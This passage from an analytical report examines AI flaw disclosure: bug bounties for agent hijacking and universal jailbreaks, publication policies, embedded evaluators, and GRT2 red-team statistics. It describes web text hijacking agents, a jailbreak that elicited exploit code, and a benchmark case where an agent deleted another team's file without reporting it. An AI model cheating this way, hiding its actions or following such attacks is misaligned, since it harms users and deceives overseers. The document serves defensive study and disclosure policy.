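### Open bounties in late 2026

The largest developers have changed their programs since that study. It described OpenAI as sending AI problems to an unpaid form, but OpenAI now pays for some of these reports.

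In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It mainly concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. A finder can earn a reward by showing that text on a web page hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak information or act harmfully, if the attack works at least half the time. The program also covers other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account bans.

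Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2024 it objected that model problems have no direct fix, and it now in effect requires one as a condition of payment.

OpenAI's safety program offers small rewards. It launched with a maximum of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for the company's security bounty, according to Tom Quinn of the news site Digit. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that OpenAI had rewarded six reports in total and that the recent average was $250, the minimum. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems are most likely already fairly robust, but that low awareness or a strict reading of the rules may also explain the figures. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because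 OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejected or why.

OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional ones can still earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for good reports and repeat finders. For a finding rated medium, high or critical, the middle of the range is now, on average, over four times what it was before. Pogorelec describes the increase as applying to vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software and reports no new money for model behavior. If the safety maximum is still $7,500, the top security payout is now about 23 times as high.

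*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes Google's program for AI products, which pays up to $20,000. The program pays for reports of attacks that make Google's AI take harmful actions, expose a user's private data, or help with convincing phishing. It also covers attacks that steal a model's parameters or let one user manipulate another user's AI, for example through a calendar invitation. It does not pay for reports of hallucinations or of ways to get a model to produce content that breaks Google's policies.

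In August 2025, Microsoft and Meta both invited AI reports, and each had its own way of grading them. The study by Piao and colleagues is still the best evidence on both programs, though either company may have changed its terms since then. Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust rewards, and published a separate severity table for AI. It accepted adversarial inputs that reliably produced highly unexpected output. Meta paid less for some findings, such as those that gave only limited internal access.

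### Bounties by application

Developers pay for jailbreaks mainly through programs that select their participants. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across a wide range of requests. The jailbreak must get past Anthropic's classifiers, small AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic gives accepted applicants a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model for testing, then pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Under the nondisclosure agreement, participants may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

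Anthropic's reward for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons rose from up to $15,000 in an earlier announcement to $25,000 in May 2025. OpenAI has run similar contests for limited periods. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that needed several prompts. A later contest on GPT-5.5 offered $25,000 for five biological questions.

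These programs avoid two problems with paying for jailbreaks. The fixed question set gives the company an objective test and excludes trivial results, so it does not have to pay for every rewording of the same jailbreak. Because the company screens applicants, it also isn't offering the general public money to extract instructions for a biological weapon. The drawback is that people without a record in the field may never get in, and an outsider who has already found a serious jailbreak cannot simply submit it for a reward.

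### Unpaid reports

The third route is a form or address that accepts reports about model behavior without paying. OpenAI's 2024 rules directed finders to a "model behavior feedback" form so that, the company said, its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. GitHub, Dropbox, Cohere and Canva had similar arrangements in Piao and colleagues' sample. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media and other public sites. According to the forum post, Anthropic did not promise money for these, only a reply within seven days if the jailbreak worked.

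Anthropic opened another channel after a public dispute over its model Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit. Their report prompted the US government to impose export controls in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide for almost three weeks. When the model returned, Anthropic launched a HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The article doesn't mention payment for these reports.

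It is hard to know how useful the unpaid forms are. Piao and colleagues suggest that future research find out which department receives these reports, since a software engineer can patch a bug but a data scientist may have to retrain a model. At OpenAI, a finder whose jailbreak works on only one dangerous question will probably have to use such a form, because the public bounty excludes jailbreaks and the biological contests require universal jailbreaks.

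### Refusing payment and refusing a report

Most of the reasons companies give are good reasons not to pay for a report, but fewer are reasons to refuse to read one.

Whether a jailbreak affects only **the user's own session** depends on the request. The insulting poem affects no one else, but instructions for a chemical weapon could harm people who may never have used a chatbot, and someone could use the Fable 5 exploit against other people's computers. Anthropic maintained that the Amazon technique revealed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, so the danger may have been modest, but the company still had to read the report to reach that conclusion. Errors with no attacker can also affect others. Schwartz got the invented cases in his own session, and then the plaintiff and the court had to deal with them. A company can use the own-session argument to refuse payment for trivial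 jailbreaks and to ask finders not to send rude answers at all, but not to dismiss jailbreaks as a class.

Companies use **expected behavior** to mean both behavior they intended and behavior they foresaw but don't want. OpenAI's 2024 rules explain that running Python code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, is a feature of ChatGPT. A report that calls this a flaw is mistaken, and the company can reject it. With unwanted behavior such as hallucination, a company has good reason not to pay for a single example, but it may not know about a pattern like the shared package names. Calling behavior expected justifies refusing reports only when the company intended that behavior.

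**Poor reproducibility** is a reason to ask for more evidence. OpenAI's 50% threshold for hijacked agents prevents payouts for flukes but would also exclude some dangerous attacks. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, someone who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. An attacker can also place the same malicious text in front of thousands of agents. The forum post argues that 50% is far too high for this reason, but it also quotes program rules under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with high impact if the finder shows that the result was not a fluke. That standard is more sensible for payment. A report should only need to state how many attempts the finder made and how many worked.

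The best argument against an open bounty for jailbreaks is that they have no direct fix, so the company might pay indefinitely without making its model much safer. But this is a weak reason to refuse reports. Google is probably right that nobody can prevent every jailbreak, but software companies can't remove every bug either, and they still want new ones reported. Partial fixes can also work well. According to Poireault, Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI would not pay for reports of model problems because it could not fix them directly, but it still wanted the reports for its research.

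When a company rejects a report for having no security impact, the rejection may only mean that the report went to the wrong team. Amazon described hallucinations as a question of "responsible AI usage" with no clear security impact for it to verify. A security team has little basis for judging whether a chatbot's legal advice is wrong, and no obligation to spend its bounty budget on such reports. But the company that sells the chatbot has other staff it can turn to. OpenAI's safety and security teams can already reroute reports between their two programs, so a finder who picks the wrong one doesn't have to start again.

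Companies could also measure the impact of a jailbreak without treating it as a security breach. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Quartz (2026), it would score how much a jailbreak adds to what a person can do, how many tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. None of these measures requires a broken security property. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft, and it covers only jailbreaks, so it would not help the finder with the biased image generator.

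Finally, some companies exclude a kind of report because they consider the **risk too low**. GitHub described this as "a security/usability trade-off". That is often fair, since a filter strict enough to stop every bad answer would make a coding assistant unpleasant to use. A company can reasonably assess a report and decide not to pay for it or change anything. Excluding the whole category in advance is harder to defend, because a later finding may show that the risk has grown. A shortage of staff to read the reports would be a better reason for excluding the category.

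## The case for publishing some flaws without waiting for the developer

Whatever flaws a disclosure program accepts, the finder still has to decide when to publish. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first, and many people think finders owe developers that head start. Others see it only as a way to reduce harm, so they think a finder should warn the developer privately if this will protect people and can publish immediately if it won't.

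The nonprofit research lab Transluce, which tests AI models for problems such as deception and manipulation, takes this second view in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026. Transluce commits to warning developers of serious flaws before publication where the warning is "reasonably likely to reduce harm". It remains free to publish research in good faith and to press developers to fix what it finds.

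Developers' rules usually make confidentiality the default. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* requires finders who want safe harbor to keep their findings confidential "until we have agreed on coordinated disclosure", so the company can delay publication by not agreeing. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) prohibits finders from revealing even that a vulnerability exists before they receive written notice from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for sending the notice. The rule covers technical vulnerabilities in Anthropic's websites and apps, not what its models write.

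OpenAI keeps some discretion to publish when it finds flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* describes this approach as "non-public first, unless the details demand otherwise".

### Transluce's rules

Transluce divides its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a reproducible fault must meet three conditions:

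- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

A bug that exposes other users' chat histories meets all three conditions. Transluce also includes a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This makes the category wider than the CVE program's definition in one respect, but the third condition would probably exclude the attacks on AI browsers that have no clear fix, which are vulnerabilities under the CVE definition.

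Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is already public, Transluce will usually publish within 60 days of that notice. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. The *Responsible disclosure policy* of SplxAI, an AI security firm, allows 90 days by default, but SplxAI publishes as soon as the vendor releases a fix. A shorter limit is reasonable for a hosted model, since no customer has to install a patch.

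If Transluce believes that a security vulnerability affects other AI systems, it may also send the details to their developers and to platforms that host the affected models, but it does not promise to. Without a routing tool, Transluce would have to file the same report with every company, a burden that MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says falls on the finder.

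Behavioral flaws make up most of what Transluce finds in model behavior and safeguards. They include sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users), manipulation, hate speech, and a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Transluce decides case by case whether to publish them and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the developer is likely to fix it within a reasonable waiting period, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public. The category also includes the sexual grooming of minors, and a prompt that makes a model do this could help an abuser in a way that an example of flattery would not.

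### What Transluce may hold back

The policy has an exception for information hazards, meaning information that would foreseeably do more harm than good if made public. For example, Transluce may withhold details that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and may tell the developer more than it tells the public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly recommends withholding sensitive details that could enable misuse or spoil a test, while documenting the method openly. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has described what evaluators should share as an open question.

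Transluce may also withhold some of its attack prompts to test the developer's fix. If the developer blocks only the ten prompts it received, the problem will look solved unless Transluce also tests a prompt the developer has never seen.

Transluce may also publish without warning developers who have repeatedly retaliated against researchers, or who have no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor. This exception is in tension with the policy's main principle, because the developer's customers have done nothing wrong and would still benefit from a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. It makes more sense if a warning would lead to a legal threat that stops publication, or if the prospect of losing advance notice persuades developers to treat finders better. For a serious data leak, neither reason alone seems strong enough to justify skipping the warning.

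Transluce wrote its policy to meet AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025 that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations of AI. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during these evaluations. SplxAI's 90-day rule could presumably satisfy this requirement as well as a 60-day rule does. Publishing a policy commits the evaluator before it knows which company a finding will embarrass, and lets outsiders check later whether it followed its own rules.

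### What waiting gains and costs

Keeping a flaw secret gives the developer time to fix it before more attackers learn about it, but also leaves users uninformed and reduces the pressure on the developer to act. Whether the benefit of secrecy outweighs these harms depends on the flaw.

Suppose attackers are using a data leak to steal one customer's chat history a day. The developer would fix the leak 30 days after a private report but 12 days after publication, which is about the speed-up that Arora and colleagues estimated for software. Publication would also attract new attackers, who would steal another ten histories a day. In total, attackers would steal 30 customers' histories after a private report and 132 after immediate publication. Publication would do less harm only if it attracted fewer than 1.5 extra thefts a day, or if customers could protect themselves once they knew about the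 leak, perhaps by deleting their histories.

The numbers are invented, but they show why even people who favor publication usually give private notice of a leak. The notice also needs a time limit, because the thieves would take 365 histories if the company ignored the report for a year.

**A model that flatters its users** is the best case for immediate publication. Attackers gain little from knowing that a chatbot praises bad business plans, while users who know may discount its praise or choose another product. The developer may have no quick remedy, so after a 60-day wait the model could be unchanged and its users still unwarned. Publicity has limited effect, though, as invented citations kept appearing in court filings after Mata v. Avianca drew attention to the problem. If the developer could retrain the model within two weeks, waiting that long would do little harm.

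The hardest case is a severe safeguard weakness in an open-weight model, such as a prompt that reliably gets the model to help with a biological weapon. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so the weakness has no complete fix, and it is doubtful whether it meets Transluce's third condition for a security vulnerability. If it doesn't, the 60-day limit does not apply. A temporary embargo would make little sense anyway, because the prompt would be just as dangerous when the embargo ended.

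The finder can disclose different amounts of detail to different groups. The developer needs the full method to improve the next release, and companies that host the model need enough detail to put filters around their copies. The public needs to know that the safeguards are unreliable, which the finder can say without publishing the prompt. Transluce's information-hazard exception, which mentions open-weight models specifically, allows this selective disclosure.

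Withholding the prompt means readers have to trust a claim they cannot check. It may also protect people less than it seems to, because someone with enough skill can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. But a published prompt would mainly help people without that skill, and there are many more of them, so withholding it is still the better choice when the possible harm is a biological weapon.

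### Publishing scores for named models

The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results directly in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened to the public on December 1, 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

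OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The reports on Astra and Neon are dated November 17 and 18, so OpenAI and Google are very unlikely to have had 60 days' private notice of the results.

Figures on cheating are suited to publication without waiting for the developer, because they are very useful to a company deciding which agent to trust with its files and of little use to an attacker. They also matter beyond the tasks tested, since the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings.

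Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. A developer can therefore see that its model cheats but cannot rerun every case, which makes the score harder to game and to dispute.

The tracker also covers jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. Neon's safeguards against biological misuse failed in 6.2% of single attempts and Astra's in 2.9%. Gray Swan publishes these rates but not the attacks that produced them. An attacker can use the ranking to decide which model to try first, but anyone with a working jailbreak could find that out by trying several models. A business choosing between the models, or an official asking whether the safeguards work, would find it hard to get this comparison any other way.

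### Embedded assessors

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators can examine training records and internal tests that outsiders never see, but they have less freedom to publish.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was letting staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, use its internal systems much as employees do. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. METR would see the evidence and publish its conclusions.

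The arrangement soon produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Unlike an embargo on a security flaw, which ends when the fix is ready or the time runs out, this kind of redaction has no natural end. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

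OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, and the research companies Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors in November. OpenAI had set out its principles for such work in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles give developers time to fix findings before publication and let developers request redactions.

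In its pilot with OpenAI, Transluce accepted limits that its own policy would not normally impose. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI will see the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions under which it worked.

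Transluce's disclosure policy makes an exception for binding agreements, under which Transluce will try to follow the spirit of the policy. The policy's 60-day limit applies only to publicly available systems. With such an exception, readers have to read both an evaluator's published rules and the terms of its agreement with a particular company to know what it can disclose about that company.

Apollo Research negotiated somewhat different terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

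Critics doubt that the access is worth these conditions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that giving the developer too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility.

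The restrictions are easier to accept if other evaluators are still free to test released models and publish what they find. Transluce itself writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency, and it plans to continue its fully public research.

### The developers' reply

Developers object that early publication can help attackers, and some independent researchers share the concern. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticize developers' secrecy, consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer has fixed it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks to design explosives and plan attacks. They would let finders publish a high-level account after a fix or a limited waiting period, while keeping the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. During the wait, finders could still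 alert governments and other affected developers.

Anthropic's program for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 already comes close to this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company has no comparable channel for jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons.

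The objection is weak against Transluce's treatment of severe jailbreaks, since Transluce would normally report those privately too. It is stronger against publishing findings that only look harmless. For example, an evaluator might show that a chatbot gives way whenever the user claims to be an expert, and immediately publish this as a case of sycophancy. Someone else could then use the same trick to get past the model's safeguards.

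Developers also object that Transluce would have made that mistake alone. Under its policy, Transluce decides whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to act, and whether publication would help attackers. The developer may know more about all three. It may have a fix almost ready, or it may know from its logs that people are already exploiting the flaw. An evaluator also benefits from the attention a striking result brings.

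Developers' rules have a similar weakness. Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists, and a developer has an obvious interest in keeping bad news quiet. With Transluce, others can at least criticize a decision afterwards by checking it against the written criteria.

Evaluators could address much of the complaint by showing developers a behavioral finding a few days before publication, without promising to wait for a fix. The developer could correct factual errors, point out a way to exploit the finding that the evaluator had missed, or say that it was about to release a fix. A few days' delay would do users very little harm, and the evaluator would still make the final decision.

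## Whether a flaw in a probabilistic system can be proved and judged

A developer that wants reports about invented citations or biased images needs a standard of proof and people who can apply it. Repeating the finder's steps once, as an analyst would for a flaw in a web server, proves little either way, because a language model may answer the same question badly once and well the next nine times.

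The best evidence on whether this is practical comes from Generative Red Team 2 (GRT2), the DEF CON contest that produced the legal-advice report about OLMo. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) Before the contest, Cattell called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure "untested" in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*.

### Generative Red Team 2

In August 2024, 495 people took part in two days of testing OLMo together with WildGuard, a second Allen Institute model that screens for harmful requests and answers. They submitted 200 reports. A panel from the institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety organization, acted as the vendor and judged the reports. McGregor and colleagues report that the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, while DEF CON's almanac of the event gives the total as $7,850, divided among 48 people.

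The panel deliberately gave OLMo a model card with ambitious claims and few details. The card said that OLMo supported all common uses of language models, and it promised specific rates for some behaviors, such as refusing at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A finder could disprove such a claim or show that the card left out something important. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a report earned a bounty if it led the panel to change the documentation. The guide suggests, for example, picking a use such as planning scuba dives and measuring where the model is unsafe, or testing for toxicity toward groups the benchmarks leave out, such as the Māori.

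Judges graded each report in three categories. In AI Village's *Rubric*, *significance* is about whether the report describes a violation that warrants changing the card or the model. *Evidence* covers how the finder sampled the prompts, what they did to them and how many they ran. *Consistency* compares the report with published evaluations of the model. (McGregor and colleagues define the categories slightly differently and put violations of the documentation under consistency.)

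The ideal report scored "unknown" for consistency, because it concerned behavior that nobody had tested. The card already cited a benchmark on which OLMo mostly refused to write malware, so if a participant claimed that it readily did so, the judges would examine the data more closely than for a report about a cybercrime missing from the benchmark. This extra scrutiny is sensible if the benchmark is sound, but it also makes errors in the developer's own tests the hardest flaws to prove. The organizers later decided that there had been such errors. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* says they had assumed the evaluations behind the card were accurate, then saw that faulty ones could give false assurance.

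McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. To save effort, the panel started with quick checks and gave a report a full review only if it passed them. Most reports went back to the participants at the first stage because the flaw was not significant. The most common problem was a single example of a kind of failure the panel already knew about. Participants could revise and resubmit their reports, and the comments became more specific as a report advanced.

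The panel also changed the rules during judging, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. After half a day, it raised the bounty for changing the model card from $50 to $500 and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that produced a violation. It then reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 of the $50 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if it demonstrated a general failure that belonged on the card.

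### From a single prompt to a pattern

McGregor and colleagues describe two participants, and two people have published accounts that closely match those descriptions. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Dustin Farley lists winnings that total $2,350, the same amount won by the participant the paper calls the "security engineer".

Farley, an engineer, did not know what a model card was when he arrived. He began with single jailbreak prompts, and the judges asked him to quote the passage in the card that his report contradicted and to compare the claimed failure rate with the one he observed. McGregor and colleagues write that he was frustrated when the judges turned down single prompts and when they stopped paying for small jailbreaks, but that he would not have persisted without the earlier $50 payments. On the first night, he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results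 at 3 a.m. The judges wanted more data, so he added prompts and showed which versions of his technique worked and which did not. They accepted the report.

The card now warned that a certain way of altering prompts could cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%. A company building on OLMo can use that warning to decide whether it needs a stronger filter. One successful jailbreak would not have given it enough information to decide. Farley won two $500 bounties, seven of $50, and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. Another of his reports failed because he ran out of time to count the results.

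The paper's "policy researcher" appears to be Colin Shea-Blymyer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer's first bounty was for a jailbreak that switched between languages. The next day, the organizers began requiring reports in English because the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. After talking to an organizer, Shea-Blymyer realized the real target was the model card.

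Shea-Blymyer first got OLMo to agree with common misconceptions about the law, but someone had to read each answer closely to see whether it was wrong. Shea-Blymyer then asked for help with laws that don't exist. When asked to summarize Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", OLMo supplied a bill number and described the bill's aims. Any summary of a nonexistent bill is made up, so a judge could recognize the failure without legal training.

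Shea-Blymyer submitted eight such prompts with statistics on how often each worked. The judges asked for 20 different prompts, and after Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more, the report won the prize for best single submission. The discovery was less significant than the prize suggests, because the institute had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation that the participants did not see. According to Shea-Blymyer, the addition to the card said that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was not a substitute for qualified professionals. Still, the report established that a whole use of the model was unsafe, which a few wrong answers could not have done.

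GRT2 is good evidence that people with no background in evaluation can learn to write such a report in a weekend. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary disclosure program could get the same results by email, because participants could walk over to the judges' table and the organizers ran what amounted to a help desk. Staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute taught Farley to use its testing software. McGregor and colleagues believe the event would have failed without this kind of help.

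The trial also covered only one open model, over two days, with a card that its writers expected to fail. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same people would have found as much under normal bug bounty rules. McGregor and colleagues do not report whether a second panel would have reached the same verdicts, which matters to finders whose reports were rejected.

### How much evidence is enough

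The judges had good mathematical reasons to insist on data. Suppose a model card states that a model fails to refuse 1% of harmful requests. A finder tries 200 such requests and sees 8 failures, a rate of 4%. If the true rate is 1% and the trials are independent, the probability of exactly *k* failures is C(200, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 200 trials fail. Adding this up for 8 failures or more gives about 0.001. Either the card is wrong about these requests, or the finder has had a one-in-a-thousand run of luck. (This is not the probability that the card is right, which also depends on the evidence behind the card.)

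A single failure in 200 trials would prove almost nothing, because the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, even if the card's 1% failure rate is exactly right.

Eight failures are also weaker evidence if the finder tested many categories of request and reported only the worst. Suppose the finder tested 20 categories, with 200 trials in each. The chance that luck alone would produce 8 or more failures in at least one category is at most 20 × 0.001, or about 0.02. Eight failures would still be fairly strong evidence, but a search like this can make a weaker result meaningless. The table gives the chances for a model whose true failure rate is 1% in every category, assuming that the categories are independent.

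| Failures in 200 trials | Chance in one given category | Chance in at least one of 20 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 87% | almost 100% |
| 3 or more | 32% | almost 100% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 65% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 2% |

A finder who reports five failures in the worst category has probably found nothing, but a judge who sees only that category cannot know this. The finder should therefore say how many categories they tried or, better, run 200 new requests in the worst one. If that batch also has 8 failures, the 0.001 figure applies in full, because the finder chose the category before seeing the new results. The GRT2 software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't report the failures and hide the rest. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

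The calculation also assumes 200 separate requests. Farley's 3 a.m. report contained 500 answers but only 20 prompts, and rerunning a prompt mostly shows how the model handles that prompt. If one oddly worded request caused all 8 failures, the finder has found a problem with that request rather than with the whole category. This is presumably why the judges kept asking for more varied prompts.

The number of prompts a finder needs depends on the size of the gap. Twenty were enough for the nonexistent laws because OLMo invented answers so often. Shea-Blymyer raises a harder case, in which a model refuses 95% of toxic questions in testing but only 90% of those about left-handed people. If a finder asked 20 questions about left-handed people, a model that refused 95% of them would still fail two or more times in 26% of such tests. A very large sample, on the other hand, can detect differences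 too small to matter. If a finder saw 1,100 failures in 100,000 requests, the evidence against a claimed rate of 1% would be about as strong as for 8 failures in 200, but a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would hardly justify a new model card.

The 1% also depends on which requests are counted. When AI Village announced GRT2, it warned that "Lying with statistics is possible on both sides". A finder can choose the prompts that look worst, and a developer can choose a benchmark on which its model does well. Farley's report identified a condition under which the 90% refusal rate no longer held, but it did not disprove that rate for ordinary requests. The card now describes that condition.

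### When one failure is enough

A finder needs statistics to prove a flaw when the developer tolerates some failures, but when the acceptable number is zero, one verified failure is enough. Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will never show one customer's chat history to another. If it does so once, further trials can show how common the problem is but can't make it acceptable. The same standard applies to usable instructions for a biological weapon because, as *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out, a terrorist group needs only one successful jailbreak.

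The finder still has to show that the failure was real. A chatbot can invent a plausible conversation, so the company has to compare an apparently leaked conversation with its records. An expert may need to judge whether weapon instructions would work.

A developer can never prove that it has met a standard of zero failures. If it changes the model and then sees no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be close to 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would pass that test about 5% of the time. The developer can close the report, but it should be ready to reopen it.

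Treating every failure as a flaw would be impractical. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) points out that a model that correctly refuses 99% of requests for toxic text will still produce billions of toxic passages. If every prompt that produced one counted as a vulnerability, a company with a duty to disclose vulnerabilities might have to report billions, even if they all had the same cause. A developer could instead publish a short list of outcomes for which one failure is enough to prove a flaw, and ask for failure rates on everything else.

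OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty applies its 50% threshold only to attacks that hijack an agent. Reports of other potentially harmful actions by agents must show "plausible and material harm", but the program states no rate for them. The announcement does not say how many attempts a finder must make to meet the threshold, and a small number leaves the true rate uncertain. For example, five successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

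### What counts as a failure

Someone has to define a failure before anyone can count failures. Most participants in GRT2 tried to get harmful answers past the filter, and the judges found that the harm sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information. For example, a murderer or a novelist might ask how a poison works.

These decisions can change the statistical result. If the judges decide that four of the eight failures in the example were harmless, the finder is left with four failures in 200, which would happen by luck about 14% of the time. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that GRT2's judges evaluated the reports by hand throughout the weekend, and concludes that deciding what counts as a failure or a harm is often still deeply subjective.

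Judgments of harm also vary between countries. In late 2024, Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, and the organization Humane Intelligence ran a contest in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four language models for bias, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Before testing, the organizers worked with participants to identify the three main bias concerns in each country. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consulting people when writing the guidelines, so that the threshold for "harmful" matches their society's expectations.

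Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that 86.1% of the bias incidents took a single prompt. The 70% in the headline depends partly on how much testing people did in each language. A program with GRT2's English-only rule would have rejected the regional-language reports. That rule was understandable for a small panel with two days, but a company that sells a chatbot in Thailand should be able to find a reviewer who reads Thai.

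Judging some reports requires specialist knowledge. The GRT2 panel could consult legal experts, and it used reference tools to check, for example, whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues suspect that they were able to judge every report partly because the hackers had such similar experience. One way to reduce the need for experts is to design tests whose results a layperson can check, as with the nonexistent laws. This works for invented bills and court cases but would not help with a drug dose that is slightly too high.

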